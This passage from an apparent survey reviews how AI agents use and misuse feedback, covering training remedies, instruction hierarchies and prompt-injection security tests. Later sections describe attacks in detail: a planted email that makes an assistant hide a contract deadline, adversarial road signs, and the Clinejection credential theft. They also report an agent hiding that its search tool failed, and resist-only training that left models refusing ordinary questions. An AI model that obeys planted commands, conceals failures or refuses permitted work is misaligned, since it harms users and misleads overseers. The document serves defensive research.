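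This experiment doesn't rule out deference to critics, because its user supplies information before the agent has committed itself and doesn't disagree with anything. The bare objections used by Ming and colleagues are a better test, since they contain no false fact to believe. On school science, GPT-4o lost about 20 points to bare objections and 42 to the hypercritical judge with invented studies. Roughly half of its loss would then come from the objection alone, and the rest from what the objection claimed. For Qwen2.5, the objection alone accounts for less than a quarter of the loss.

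Accumulation is the hardest of the three to isolate. GPT-4o collapsed when every search result was misleading, but accumulation may not be the cause, because the agent also never received the right page. Two other results suggest that the amount of accumulated text matters less than the missing evidence. In a separate experiment, Kumar and colleagues gave two models the source text for each question together with three unrelated documents, and accuracy hardly changed. When Ming and colleagues let the hypercritical judge object four times in a row, the accuracy of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 alternately fell and rose, and answers commonly went from right to wrong to right to wrong to right. The agents appear to have responded to the latest objection each time, since accumulated criticism should have moved them away from the correct answer and kept them away.

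A cleaner test would give the agent one correct result in every run and vary only the number of false results. It would also need questions that the agent reliably answers correctly on its own, so that a failure couldn't be due to a lack of knowledge.

An agent's response to wrong feedback also depends on the other evidence it has. In *ToolGate* (2026), agents answered questions about images and could call tools to analyse them. When the agent's answer was right and the tool's output was wrong, the agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). This is over-reliance in the strict sense, because the image contained the evidence against the tool. The rate is much lower than the override rates for text, possibly because an image is firmer evidence than a memory. The figure is approximate because a language model labelled the tool outputs, and two labelling runs disagreed on 35%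 of them.

### Irrelevant and redundant messages

Kumar and colleagues asked two models 500 factual questions with different material attached. Unrelated text did little harm when the right source was also attached, but a lot when it was all the model had.

| Material supplied | Llama-3.1-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 44.6% |
| Text that belongs to another question | 20.0% | 20.4% |
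| A plausible false answer | 35.8% | 32.8% |
| The correct source text | 92.6% | 94.8% |

Irrelevant text reduced Claude Haiku's correct answers by more than half, a larger drop than the plausible falsehood caused. An agent that trusts the supplied text will look for the answer there, find nothing, and perhaps report that the question has no answer, whereas a false answer at least has the right form. The false answer made no clear difference for Llama (the 4-point gap could be chance), probably because Llama had fewer correct answers to lose.

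Redundant feedback has had much less attention. The closest case is the revise-only instruction, which contains no claim. Its effect ranged from a small gain on IFEval to a loss of 19 points on GSM8K. A redundant message such as "You have now opened the file" would probably do less harm because it doesn't prompt the agent to change anything, but the GSM8K result is a reason to test this.

### Correct feedback that agents don't use

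*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that language models can resist criticism. The models had up to ten attempts at each question. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and often the full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer.

The explanations helped a lot. With them, Llama-4-Maverick eventually solved 73.3% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 46.6% when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But all the models levelled off below the score they would have reached by using all the feedback. On the mathematics problems, even the best fell 15% to 25% short. For Claude 3.7, with and without extended reasoning, a labelling model classified 63% to 100% of the remaining errors as failures to use clear and accurate feedback.

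Some of what Jiang and colleagues call "resistance" is inability. No model got above 20% on multiplication in base 16, and a model that can't do the multiplication won't succeed just because someone points out the wrong line. Inability is a weaker explanation for failures on multiple-choice questions. GPQA questions have four options, so an agent that ruled out each rejected answer would be right by its fourth attempt at the latest. Yet Llama-4-Maverick reached only 85.9% after ten attempts when told only that it was wrong. The models tended to return to the same one or two options.

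Jiang and colleagues looked for the cause of models' resistance to feedback, but mostly ruled out possible explanations. Models were no more resistant when they had been more confident in their first answer, when the question concerned a well-known subject, or when the solution needed more steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions.

Results are more favourable for feedback from real users. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared how well models improved flawed responses with and without the user's comment. On natural conversations, a large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it, while a small model did so in 53% with it and 26% without. Users often complain about something that the model could not have known they wanted, and such complaints may be easier to act on than a note about a faulty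 proof.

An agent can be both gullible and stubborn, because abandoning an answer is easier than finding a better one. An agent that changes its answer after 60% of objections, picking at random from the other three options, will abandon 60% of its correct answers and repair only 20% of its wrong ones. GPT-4o did somewhat better on the graduate science questions. Under the hypercritical judge that cited invented studies, it abandoned about 63% of its correct answers and repaired 31% of its wrong ones. Making such an agent change its mind less often would save some correct answers but lose some repairs.

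## Intervention studies: making agents less dependent on feedback

Remedies for over-reliance on feedback need to be tested with helpful feedback as well as with missing, misleading or hostile feedback. Developers have tried changing what agents learn, adding checks before agents act, and ranking the people and programs that send them messages. These remedies often help only a little when feedback is bad, and several also make agents worse at accepting valid corrections.

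### Removing feedback during training

The simplest idea is to blank the feedback at random in some training episodes. If a share s of the episodes is silent, the training loss becomes

(1 − s) × (loss with messages) + s × (loss without messages)

When the messages are perfect, copying them reduces the first term to zero but doesn't reduce the second, so the network also has to learn to use its camera. Copying is still the best policy whenever a message arrives. Removing messages during training should therefore help a robot that waits for hints, but it should not make the robot less likely to follow a false one.

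No published study seems to have trained the same agent with and without random removal of language feedback, then compared the two versions when no feedback was given. Xi and colleagues gave their agent a message at every training step. The closest test is in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), which trains language-model agents while randomly replacing tool results with an error message that the tool isn't available. Replacing a few results made little difference to the final success rate, but replacing many made training slower and less stable and lowered performance. All the final tests used working tools, so they measure how this training affects performance when feedback is available, but not whether it helps when feedback is missing.

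In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model attempts each problem several times and gets a hint only if every attempt earns the same reward, because identical rewards give it nothing to learn from. The purpose is faster learning, but the model also practices mostly without hints on problems it can partly solve alone.

### Mixing in false feedback

False messages affect the loss differently. Suppose the bin opens in one of two equally common ways, the robot's view of the bin indicates the correct way 95% of the time, and the training target is always the correct action. The table gives the lowest average loss, in natural-log units, that each kind of policy can reach.

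| Policy uses | All messages true | 10% of messages false |
|---|---|---|
| Message only | 0 | 0.33 |
| Camera only | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0 | 0.12 |

Once a tenth of the messages are false, the policy that uses both sources does clearly better than the one that copies.

Training with noise only works if the correct action still earns the reward. The language model LongCat was therefore trained on tasks that stayed solvable after unclear instructions and faulty tool results were added. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes scores as equal or slightly better than without the noise on standard tests, and much better under noisy conditions. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) also reports gains in both settings. But in an ablation that removed its controls on how noise enters the training, the method scored lower on all four measures than training with no noise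 (13.25 against 16.00 on the first).

In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters trained on randomly varied faults scored 64.3% on clean tasks and 46.1% under MisDesc, a perturbation that apparently makes tool descriptions misleading. A model of the same size trained only on clean examples scored 59.8% and 18.6%. The faults may not explain the whole difference, because the first model learned from rewards and the second by imitation. An 8-billion-parameter model from another project, which also learned from rewards, scored 67.8% and 32.4%. It trailed the first model by about 14 points under MisDesc, a gap barely outside the margin of error.

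Yang and colleagues report less encouraging results. They trained three models on factual questions with synthetic search results, then tested them on real search results with the answers changed. One method trained the model to imitate successful runs, including runs in which it had resisted a false result. Preference training used pairs of responses to the same false result and favoured the one that resisted it. The third method rewarded correct answers, whether the search results were true or false. Each table cell gives accuracy with correct results, followed by the adoption rate for false ones.

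| Model | Before | Imitation | Preference pairs | Reward for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 92.8 / 83.1 | 90.7 / 78.6 | 91.1 / 78.4 | 92.1 / 80.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.5 / 68.8 | 85.6 / 78.6 | 93.8 / 67.4 | 94.7 / 71.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95.5 / 67.2 | 91.9 / 71.6 | 95.2 / 66.1 | 95.5 / 68.1 |

Imitation training made two of the three models adopt misleading feedback more often and made all three less accurate. Only preference training lowered adoption in every model, by one to five points. Larger training runs might do better, but adding examples of resisting misleading feedback isn't enough by itself.

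### Training on good and bad critiques

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* trains on a balanced mix of pairs that favour resisting a critic and pairs that favour accepting the critique. With only one kind, a model could learn to always keep its first answer or always accept the critique. With the balanced mix, either shortcut is wrong about half the time, so the model has to find something that separates good critiques from bad ones.

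To make the pairs, two small language models debate trivia questions. At each turn they write several replies, following prompts to argue in different styles, to give in or to hold firm. Each reply starts a separate branch of the debate. A reply gets one point if its answer is right, plus the points of all the replies that follow from it. Training favours the higher-scoring of two replies to the same message. The table gives the results in percent for Llama 3.1 70B, averaged over three runs.

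| Training | Keeps a right answer when challenged | Accepts a right answer | Accuracy before and after "Are you sure?" | Adopts misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 73.1 → 40.1 | 60.8 |
| Accept only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 65.2 → 55.7 | 85.8 |
| Resist only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 43.9 → 43.5 | 15.1 |
| Balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 | 73.2 → 73.4 | 22.7 |

A developer who tested only for misinformation would have chosen the resist-only model, which had almost stopped accepting corrections. Some resist-only training runs produced models that refused to answer questions, which also explains the low accuracy before anyone challenged the answers. Balanced training did not lower accuracy in this way.

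In a smaller model with balanced training, the probabilities that the model gave to its own answer and to the critic's were enough to predict whether it would switch to the critic's answer, with about 96% accuracy. The model seems to have learned to choose whichever answer it finds more plausible. That works for trivia, where the model often recognizes a right answer that it failed to produce. It wouldn't help a robot decide whether somebody has moved the bin into the hall, because the robot has no prior knowledge of that.

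Other remedies against sycophancy also tend to make models more stubborn. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopt a position when the user endorses it and when a source described as reliable does. Remedies that lowered the first rate also lowered the second, by closely correlated amounts (0.87). On half of the questions, the model's initial answer was wrong and the endorsed one was right, so the remedies also prevented some valid corrections.

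*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) finds a similar trade-off between resisting pressure and responding to evidence, sometimes even when training targets both. This is probably because giving in to pressure and responding to evidence rely on overlapping parts of the network. Steering, which adds a chosen direction to the network's internal activations while it runs, separated the two only modestly, and how much it helped depended on the model.

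Part of the trade-off may come from short replies. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), suppressing one behaviour also suppressed the other when the model couldn't finish its reasoning. When it had room to finish, the two were no longer suppressed together, and self-correction became the larger effect. Longer replies take more time and computation, but they are easy to try before retraining a model.

*ReCrit* (2026) uses a reward that scores four cases separately (wrong to right, right to wrong, right throughout and wrong throughout). This lets a developer penalize an agent for abandoning a right answer without penalizing it for correcting a wrong one. A reward based only on the final answer treats keeping a right answer and correcting a wrong one as the same success.

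### Making a robot need the sentence

The robot arms that fetched the usual object whatever the instruction said have the opposite fault, and need training that makes them depend more on language. *When Vision Overrides Language* describes their choice of action a, given the camera image o and the sentence l, with Bayes' rule:

P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) × P(l | a, o)

The robot's choice of action depends on what it would do from the image alone and on how well the sentence fits each action. Suppose that 98 of 100 kitchen demonstrations fetch the bottle and the other two fetch the tin, and that the robot treats "Fetch the tin" as nine times more likely to accompany fetching the tin than fetching the bottle. Given that instruction, the robot has only a 16% chance of fetching the tin. If half the demonstrations had fetched the tin, the chance would be 90%.

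*CAST* (2025) changes the first factor without collecting new demonstrations. For a moment in an existing recording, a vision-language model generates another instruction that would make sense there and a simple movement command. A second policy, trained only to carry out such commands, generates the matching actions, which are added to the recording as an alternative ending. The same image now appears with several instructions and several correct actions, so a policy that ignores the instruction can't reach a low loss. *CAST* reports that this improves instruction following.

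*APT* addresses another imbalance in the data. A recording with T steps contains T pairs of images and actions but only one sentence, so a network that starts from random weights learns the link from image to action first. *APT* pretrains the part of the network that produces actions on more balanced data and reports that this improves performance on new instructions.

Both remedies increase the damage a false instruction can do. For example, if an owner says "tin" but means "bottle", a robot that follows the instruction will fetch the tin.

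### Checking a message and falling back

Some remedies change how the agent handles each message without changing its training. Yang and colleagues tested three prompt additions on six models. They told the agent to check tool results against what it already knew and the demands of the task ("compare"), to check conflicting results with more tool calls ("verify"), or to report conflicts to the user ("disclose"). The table again gives accuracy when tool results are correct, then the adoption rate for false ones.

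| Tool | No addition | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 94.2 / 75.4 | 90.9 / 67.6 | 94.2 / 70.0 | 93.3 / 72.0 |
| Document summaries | 68.1 / 39.0 | 63.7 / 29.3 | 69.9 / 35.2 | 66.4 / 38.0 |
| Calculations | 99.8 / 40.2 | 100.0 / 31.2 | 99.9 / 30.4 | 99.9 / 38.6 |

In search, the "compare" prompt loses 3.3 correct answers per hundred when the tool is right and avoids 7.8 false ones per hundred when it is wrong. If losing a correct answer matters as much as avoiding a false one, the prompt is worth using only when more than 30% of results are false. The "verify" prompt did not reduce accuracy, but it needs extra tool calls. These effects are more consistent than those of the warnings in MIRAGE, which helped only where the agent could see and fix the fault. Even with the best prompt, agents still repeated two thirds of the false search results.

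A simple classifier could use the internal activations of three models to tell correct calculator results from false ones almost perfectly, so detection isn't the agents' main difficulty. When Yang and colleagues used that signal to steer the models, they generally adopted false results less often, but their accuracy rose only slightly. At the strongest setting, all three models also became less accurate when the calculator was correct.

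A stricter remedy keeps doubtful messages away from the agent altogether. Zhang and colleagues tested this rule for search results:

1. Run the same query twice, independently.
2. Divide the number of different words that the two results share by the number of different words in both together.
3. If the ratio is at least 0.5, pass the result to the agent.
4. Otherwise, tell the agent that the search found nothing, so that it falls back on what it already knows.

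For example, if one result contains 40 distinct words, the other contains 35, and they share 15, the ratio is 15/60, or 0.25, and the agent receives neither result.

The rule never let a false result through in the tests with Qwen2.5-7B, but it also blocked many true ones. When 30% of results are false, two independent results are both true only 49% of the time, and the rule accepted 51%. Whether this helps depends on how good the agent is alone. Let c be the share of correct results, and let A, B and W be the scores with accurate, bad and withheld feedback, as before. If each episode has one message and false results never match, the expected score is c²A + (1 − c²)W with the rule and cA + (1 − c)B without it. The rule therefore helps when

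W − B > c(A − W)

This holds for the invented Robot 1 whenever some messages are false, but never for Robot 2, which waits for hints. At c = 0.7, the rule would reduce the number of tasks Robot 2 finishes from about 72 in 100 to 52.

The formula can be checked against the changes that Zhang and colleagues measured on HotpotQA, using their published values of A, B and W.

| False results | Qwen2.5-7B, predicted | Qwen2.5-7B, measured | Llama-3.1-8B, predicted | Llama-3.1-8B, measured |
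|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.6 | +0.5 | −6.8 | −1.7 |
| 50% | +3.2 | +3.6 | −7.7 | −3.3 |
| 70% | +7.6 | +5.9 | −5.6 | −4.8 |

It gets the direction right in all six cases but overstates the loss for Llama, perhaps because an agent can search again after a rejected result. The pattern also holds within a single model. With 70% of results false, the rule raised Qwen's success rate by 27 points on the 73 questions it could answer directly and lowered it by one point on the other 227. Just telling the agents to be sceptical raised their scores by 1.4 to 5.7 points, for Llama as well as Qwen.

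The rule catches only errors that differ from one attempt to the next. It would miss the false calculator in the same study, which gave the same wrong number every time, as any competent attacker would.

### Learning whom to trust and when to ask

An agent can also judge a speaker by past performance, as policy shaping does with a teacher's "right" and "wrong" labels. *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) tested an agent that considers five types of adviser, ranging from one who suggests random actions to one who almost always suggests the best action. The agent uses the suggestions and its own observations to update the probability of each type. The suggestions are actions, not sentences, so the agent does not have to interpret them.

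In Tag, a game of pursuit on a grid where scores are negative and higher is better, an agent without advice scored −10.7. When a poor adviser spoke at every step, an agent that always obeyed scored −13.7, while one that estimated the adviser's reliability scored −8.0. With a good adviser, they scored −3.3 and −2.8. The agent that estimated reliability did better with both advisers, and even with the poor one it did better than the agent without advice.

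The results were less favourable when the agent had to spend a turn asking for each suggestion. With a random adviser, the learning agent soon stopped asking (0.33 requests per round), but it still scored −11.28, slightly below the −10.77 of an agent without advice. An agent that wrongly assumed the adviser was good asked over 21 times per round and scored −15.01. Asmar and Kochenderfer also tried a version that allows for advisers who improve or get worse. It adapted faster when the adviser changed, but it kept asking the random adviser for suggestions and scored −12.64.

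Caution can also make an agent miss good advice. In a second game, where each request deducted one point, the learning agent never asked for advice, even when the adviser was good. An agent that assumed the adviser was good gained 1.3 points from such requests. An agent that starts out doubtful and loses points for each request may never learn that the advice is worth requesting.

An agent can also ask for confirmation, which differs slightly from asking for advice because the agent already has a message and is checking it ("Did you mean the lid?"). The navigation system I2EDL does this when its detector flags a word as possibly wrong. Asking for confirmation can correct a slip of the tongue, but someone who believes that the bin has a lid will repeat the mistake.

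### Ranking instructions by source

Language model developers have mostly focused on who gives an instruction. In an instruction hierarchy, the system's operator outranks the application developer, who outranks the user, and text returned by tools ranks last. Under the rule in *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), the model starts with all possible responses and goes down the ranks, keeping only those that satisfy each instruction. It skips any instruction that would leave no responses. Suppose the owner has said "Keep the front door locked" and a web page contains the instruction "Unlock the front door". No response satisfies both, so the model skips the web page's instruction and keeps the door locked.

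To train a model to follow high-priority rules, Guo and colleagues at OpenAI wrote simple ones that a program can check, such as never revealing a PIN. A second language model tried messages that might make the trained model break the rule, and the trained model earned a reward for keeping it. A model could often earn this reward by refusing everything, so they added harmless requests that only look forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure.

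After training, GPT-5 Mini resolved 94.1% of conflicts correctly across 16 tests, up from 84.1%. In a separate test, people who could keep refining their attacks succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%. Science and mathematics scores hardly changed, but the model's win rate against an older model on ordinary chat answers fell from 71% to 66%. Leaving harmless requests out of the training made the model slightly more robust (95.7% instead of 94.1%) but much less useful. Its score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness score on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

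Other models follow the ranking less reliably. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tests 14 open-weight models on conflicting instructions whose wording stays the same. In tasks with tools and files, the models followed a policy less often when it came first in the system message than when it came first in a labelled user message, in every configuration tested. When an operator's instruction came first and conflicted with a later instruction, the Qwen models followed the later one more than half the time, so the order of the messages could matter more than their rank.

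Four ranks are also too few for an agent that receives instructions from several tools, files and other agents. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) assigns each instruction a priority value when the agent runs, instead of fixing the ranks during training. Its benchmark has 853 tasks with up to 12 levels, and *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes from the results that conflicts between instructions at this many levels remain unsolved. According to *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), a model can fail to find the relevant instructions, to work out which of them still apply, or to write a response that obeys only those.

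Even a model that did all this perfectly would know only whose instructions to follow. Authority determines what the robot should do about the front door, but it has no bearing on facts such as how the bin opens. If the owner says the bin is in the kitchen and a low-ranked sensor reports it in the hall, the sensor is probably right, and a robot that believed the owner because of rank would search the wrong room. The outdated instruction files in programming projects pose the same problem, because they have the project owners' authority but are wrong.

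A label for reliability would be more relevant than one for rank, but agents have so far made little use of reliability labels. Yang and colleagues added labels to false search results and told six models to take them into account. Without labels, the models adopted 75.4% of the false answers. They adopted 72.2% when the label named the news agency Reuters and 71.1% when it named the social network X. When the label rated reliability as "High" or "Low", they adopted 74.9% and 70.3%, respectively. The study labelled only false results, so it doesn't show whether "Low" would also make agents reject true ones.

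### From one fault to another

The remedies carry over best to faults that resemble the ones in training. Guo and colleagues trained a model on simple rules about format and secrets, and it also improved on conflicts that a program can't grade and on instructions hidden in tool results. All of these are conflicts between instructions, so the results don't show that the model would reject a false statement.

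Balanced training on trivia also helped with everyday reasoning. When a 70B model without this training discussed reasoning questions with a weaker 8B model, the pair averaged 78.5% if the weaker model spoke first and 73.2% if the stronger one did. With balanced training for the stronger model, the averages were 77.7% and 78.5%, so the order hardly mattered. But here too, as in training, the model was responding to a partner that disagreed with it. These experiments did not test whether it would also question a search result or a calculator.

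It also seems that no one has tested whether training an agent with missing feedback makes it better at handling false feedback, or the reverse. The loss functions suggest that training with missing feedback would not help an agent handle false feedback.

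## Security tests and deployment reports: hostile language and the safety case

Most of the false messages described so far were honest mistakes or experimenters' imitations of them. An attacker can choose when a message is false, rewrite it until it works, and try to cause more harm than a failed task. In recent tests, hidden text regularly took over the weakest agents but rarely the best. It is much less clear how often attackers try this, or how much harm an agent can do once it obeys them.

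### What an attacker adds

An attacker can save a lie for a task where it matters, whereas an outdated manual is wrong on every task, including those where the error doesn't matter. Assistants that keep notes between conversations make this easier for the attacker. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* describes how a false fact, planted once, can influence a decision weeks later. An expert quoted in the article says that most demonstrations of the technique have come from security researchers and that attackers don't yet use it widely.

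Attackers can also adapt. VentureBeat reports figures from February 2026 showing that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen, succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts the rate reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards on. Software can also adapt attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learned through self-play to attack other models, so that developers can find weaknesses before release.

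An attacker may also achieve his goal while the task appears complete. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text planted in a marketing email gets the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Nothing in the summary looks wrong, and the user misses the deadline. Security researchers therefore count how often the attacker succeeds.

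### False information and planted commands

In the 2024 position paper *A Trembling House of Cards?*, Mo, Liao and colleagues imagine an agent that shops for T-shirts. A dishonest seller could invent good reviews, or hide an instruction in a product picture telling the agent to choose that shirt. The fake reviews give the agent a false belief about which shirt is best, but it still pursues its user's goal. If it follows a planted command such as the hidden instruction, it serves the attacker's goal instead.

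In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants commands in material that an agent reads. In the direct kind, users try to override the developer's rules. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, direct attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time and indirect attacks 3.77%.

A planted command can do more damage than a false review, because it can make the agent do anything it has permission to do, while a false review can at worst cause a bad purchase. But an agent that refused every command from a stranger would still believe false reviews, because ranking instructions by source doesn't show which statements are true. The two kinds of hostile language also overlap, since a robot that believes the statement "The owner has asked for the front door to be unlocked" will unlock the door.

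### How often agents act on planted text

Dziemian and colleagues held a public competition with several AI developers and with government institutes in Britain and the United States. Over three weeks, 464 people attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models in 41 scenarios. Each attacker controlled one piece of text, such as an email or a code comment, and could see the conversation up to that point. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply.

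The attackers succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3.2% of the total. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, since real attackers seldom know so much about the conversation. However, these averages include failed attempts by beginners, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results.

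Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, turned the best attacks into a benchmark, which developers now use in their system cards (the safety reports they publish with new models). The table combines results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). "Mixed tasks" refers to Gray Swan's benchmark, which covers coding, computer use and other tools. "Probes" are programs that inspect incoming text for planted commands.

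| Reported by | Agent and task | Attempts per scenario | Extra defences | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, mixed tasks | 1 | None | 0.2% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, mixed tasks | 15 | None | 2.0% |
| Anthropic | GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed tasks | 15 | Any in the public service | 20.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed tasks | 15 | Unspecified | 27.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, mixed tasks | 15 | Safeguards on | 8.5% |
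| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, coding | 200 | None | 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, coding | 200 | Probes | 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, web browser | 10 | None | 11 of 129 scenarios |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, web browser | 10 | Probes and a filter on actions | 0 of 129 scenarios |

Anthropic and OpenAI got different results for GPT-5.6 Sol, probably because Anthropic used 1,130 attacks and OpenAI used 1,810, some of them newer. So the 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 8.5% for Astra aren't directly comparable.

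In the coding test without probes, only 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but with 200 attempts per scenario, at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios (about 33%). If every attempt had the same 0.56% chance of success, the expected share would be about 67% (1 − 0.9944²⁰⁰), so the successes were concentrated in certain scenarios. The average per attempt therefore understates the danger in those scenarios and overstates it in the others. The attacking program had practised on earlier models, so one that practised on Opus 5 might have done better.

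By December 2026, models differed widely in how well they resisted attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. The figures come from Gray Swan's public tracker. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for these public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control, though it also does private evaluations for AI developers.

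The browser test recorded no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% on similar scenarios and is no guarantee against other attacks. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that an outside firm recorded no successes in 720 runs against Anthropic's coding agent with its automatic checks on. A researcher then designed an attack for that agent and succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of tries. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

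### Signs that a vehicle reads

Hostile text can also appear in the physical world. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put misleading signs in view of agents built on vision-language models. The agents' tasks were to choose a drone's emergency landing site, drive a car, and track an object from the air. The tests also included a real robotic vehicle. The attacking program searched systematically for effective wording, then used a second model to generate the signs. Someone with no access to an agent's software can steer it if the agent takes such a sign for an instruction.

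The robot arms that fetched the same groceries whatever they were told would probably be hard to hijack in this way. But a vehicle can't make itself safer by ignoring text, because real road signs are text too, and strangers put them up. It also can't reliably tell who wrote a sign, so ranking sources helps little. It could compare the sign with other evidence, such as a map or the movement of other cars, if it has time before acting.

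### A planted instruction in a software project

Cline is a programming agent that developers install on their own computers. Its makers used another AI agent, which had broad privileges, to sort bug reports that anyone with an account on the code-hosting site GitHub could write. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) describes finding that text planted in a report could take control of the sorting agent and, through further weaknesses in the release system, expose the credentials for publishing Cline. The flaw existed from 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026.

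On 17 February, somebody used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), this happened at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, and the company had released a corrected version by 11:23 a.m. The only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, without asking the user. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 4,000 downloads.

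The link between the planted text and the stolen credential is less direct than the headline suggests. Cline's summary confirms that an intruder used a compromised credential. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the release to an unknown person who exploited the flaw that Khan had disclosed eight days earlier. Khan says, in a note reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that he tested the flaw only on a copy of the project. If the sorting agent had had fewer privileges, or the release system had been better protected, the agent's mistake might have led only to a badly sorted bug report.

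Deployment reports prove that an attack is possible outside a laboratory, but they can't show how often it happens. That would require knowing how many agents read planted text, including those that ignored it, and nobody has that count. More reports could mean more attacks, or just more agents and better detection. The best-hidden attacks are also the least likely to be reported. The reports also don't compare the same agent with and without the hostile text, so unlike an experiment, they can't separate the text's effect from ordinary mistakes.

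Test results can't fill this gap, because they measure how often an attack succeeds once someone has attempted it. Suppose each planted text has a 0.2% chance of success, independently of the others. An agent that meets five such texts a year has about a 1% chance of obeying at least one that year. If it meets five a day, its chance over the year is more than 97%.

### Is dependence a safety weakness?

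The argument that dependence is dangerous assumes that whoever can write to the channel can steer the agent. The argument holds only if outsiders can write to the channel, the agent acts on what it reads, and its permissions allow it to do something harmful. All three conditions were met for the agent that sorted Cline's bug reports. The first is not met for a robot that takes messages only from its owner over a secure connection, however much it relies on them.

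This part of the argument concerns an agent's obedience to messages, which is different from its dependence on them. GPT-4o could answer many of the HotpotQA questions without searching, but its score collapsed when the search results were misleading. An agent can do fairly well without messages and still be misled by false ones.

A lost connection can remove an agent's competence, as the argument claims, if the agent learned to wait for messages, like the invented Robot 2. But Xi and colleagues' agents did at least as well in silence as agents that never had feedback. Losing competence is dangerous only if the agent is in the middle of something risky or hides the problem. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model gets a task that normally needs a search, but the search tool is unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose this in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. An agent that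 reports it couldn't search has failed at the task, but its user knows to look elsewhere.

Finally, one faulty source can mislead many agents at once. Anthropic warns that a single text planted on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes it. The damage spreads only if many agents use the same source and respond to it in the same way. Dziemian and colleagues found some evidence that agents respond similarly, as some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several model families.

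Shared weaknesses matter because they can make many agents fail at once. Suppose 1,000 agents read a page that has a 0.2% chance of misleading each of them. If their failures are independent, two agents fail on average, and the chance that all 1,000 fail is practically zero. If they are identical copies that always respond alike, the average is still two, but there is a 0.2% chance that all 1,000 fail, and otherwise none do. A bank can probably absorb two bad payments more easily than 1,000 in one afternoon.

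Permissions limit the harm even when the agent is completely deceived. A rule outside the model can block a transfer of private data even if the model attempts it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that works along these lines by controlling where information may flow. But an agent needs some permissions to be useful, and an attacker can misuse any action they allow. The competition deliberately used harmful actions related to the agent's own task, and an assistant that manages email has to be able to mark a message as read.

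Checking messages also helps, though not equally for every model. It cut the number of coding scenarios in which attacks succeeded from 13 to 4, but for Claude Mythos 5, attacks succeeded in 8 of the 40 coding scenarios without probes and in 11 with them, a difference that could easily be chance. A filter that looks for planted commands will probably also miss a false review, which contains no command. To catch a false review, the agent needs another source that the attacker doesn't control. A second copy of the same model may not be enough, because it may fall for the same text.

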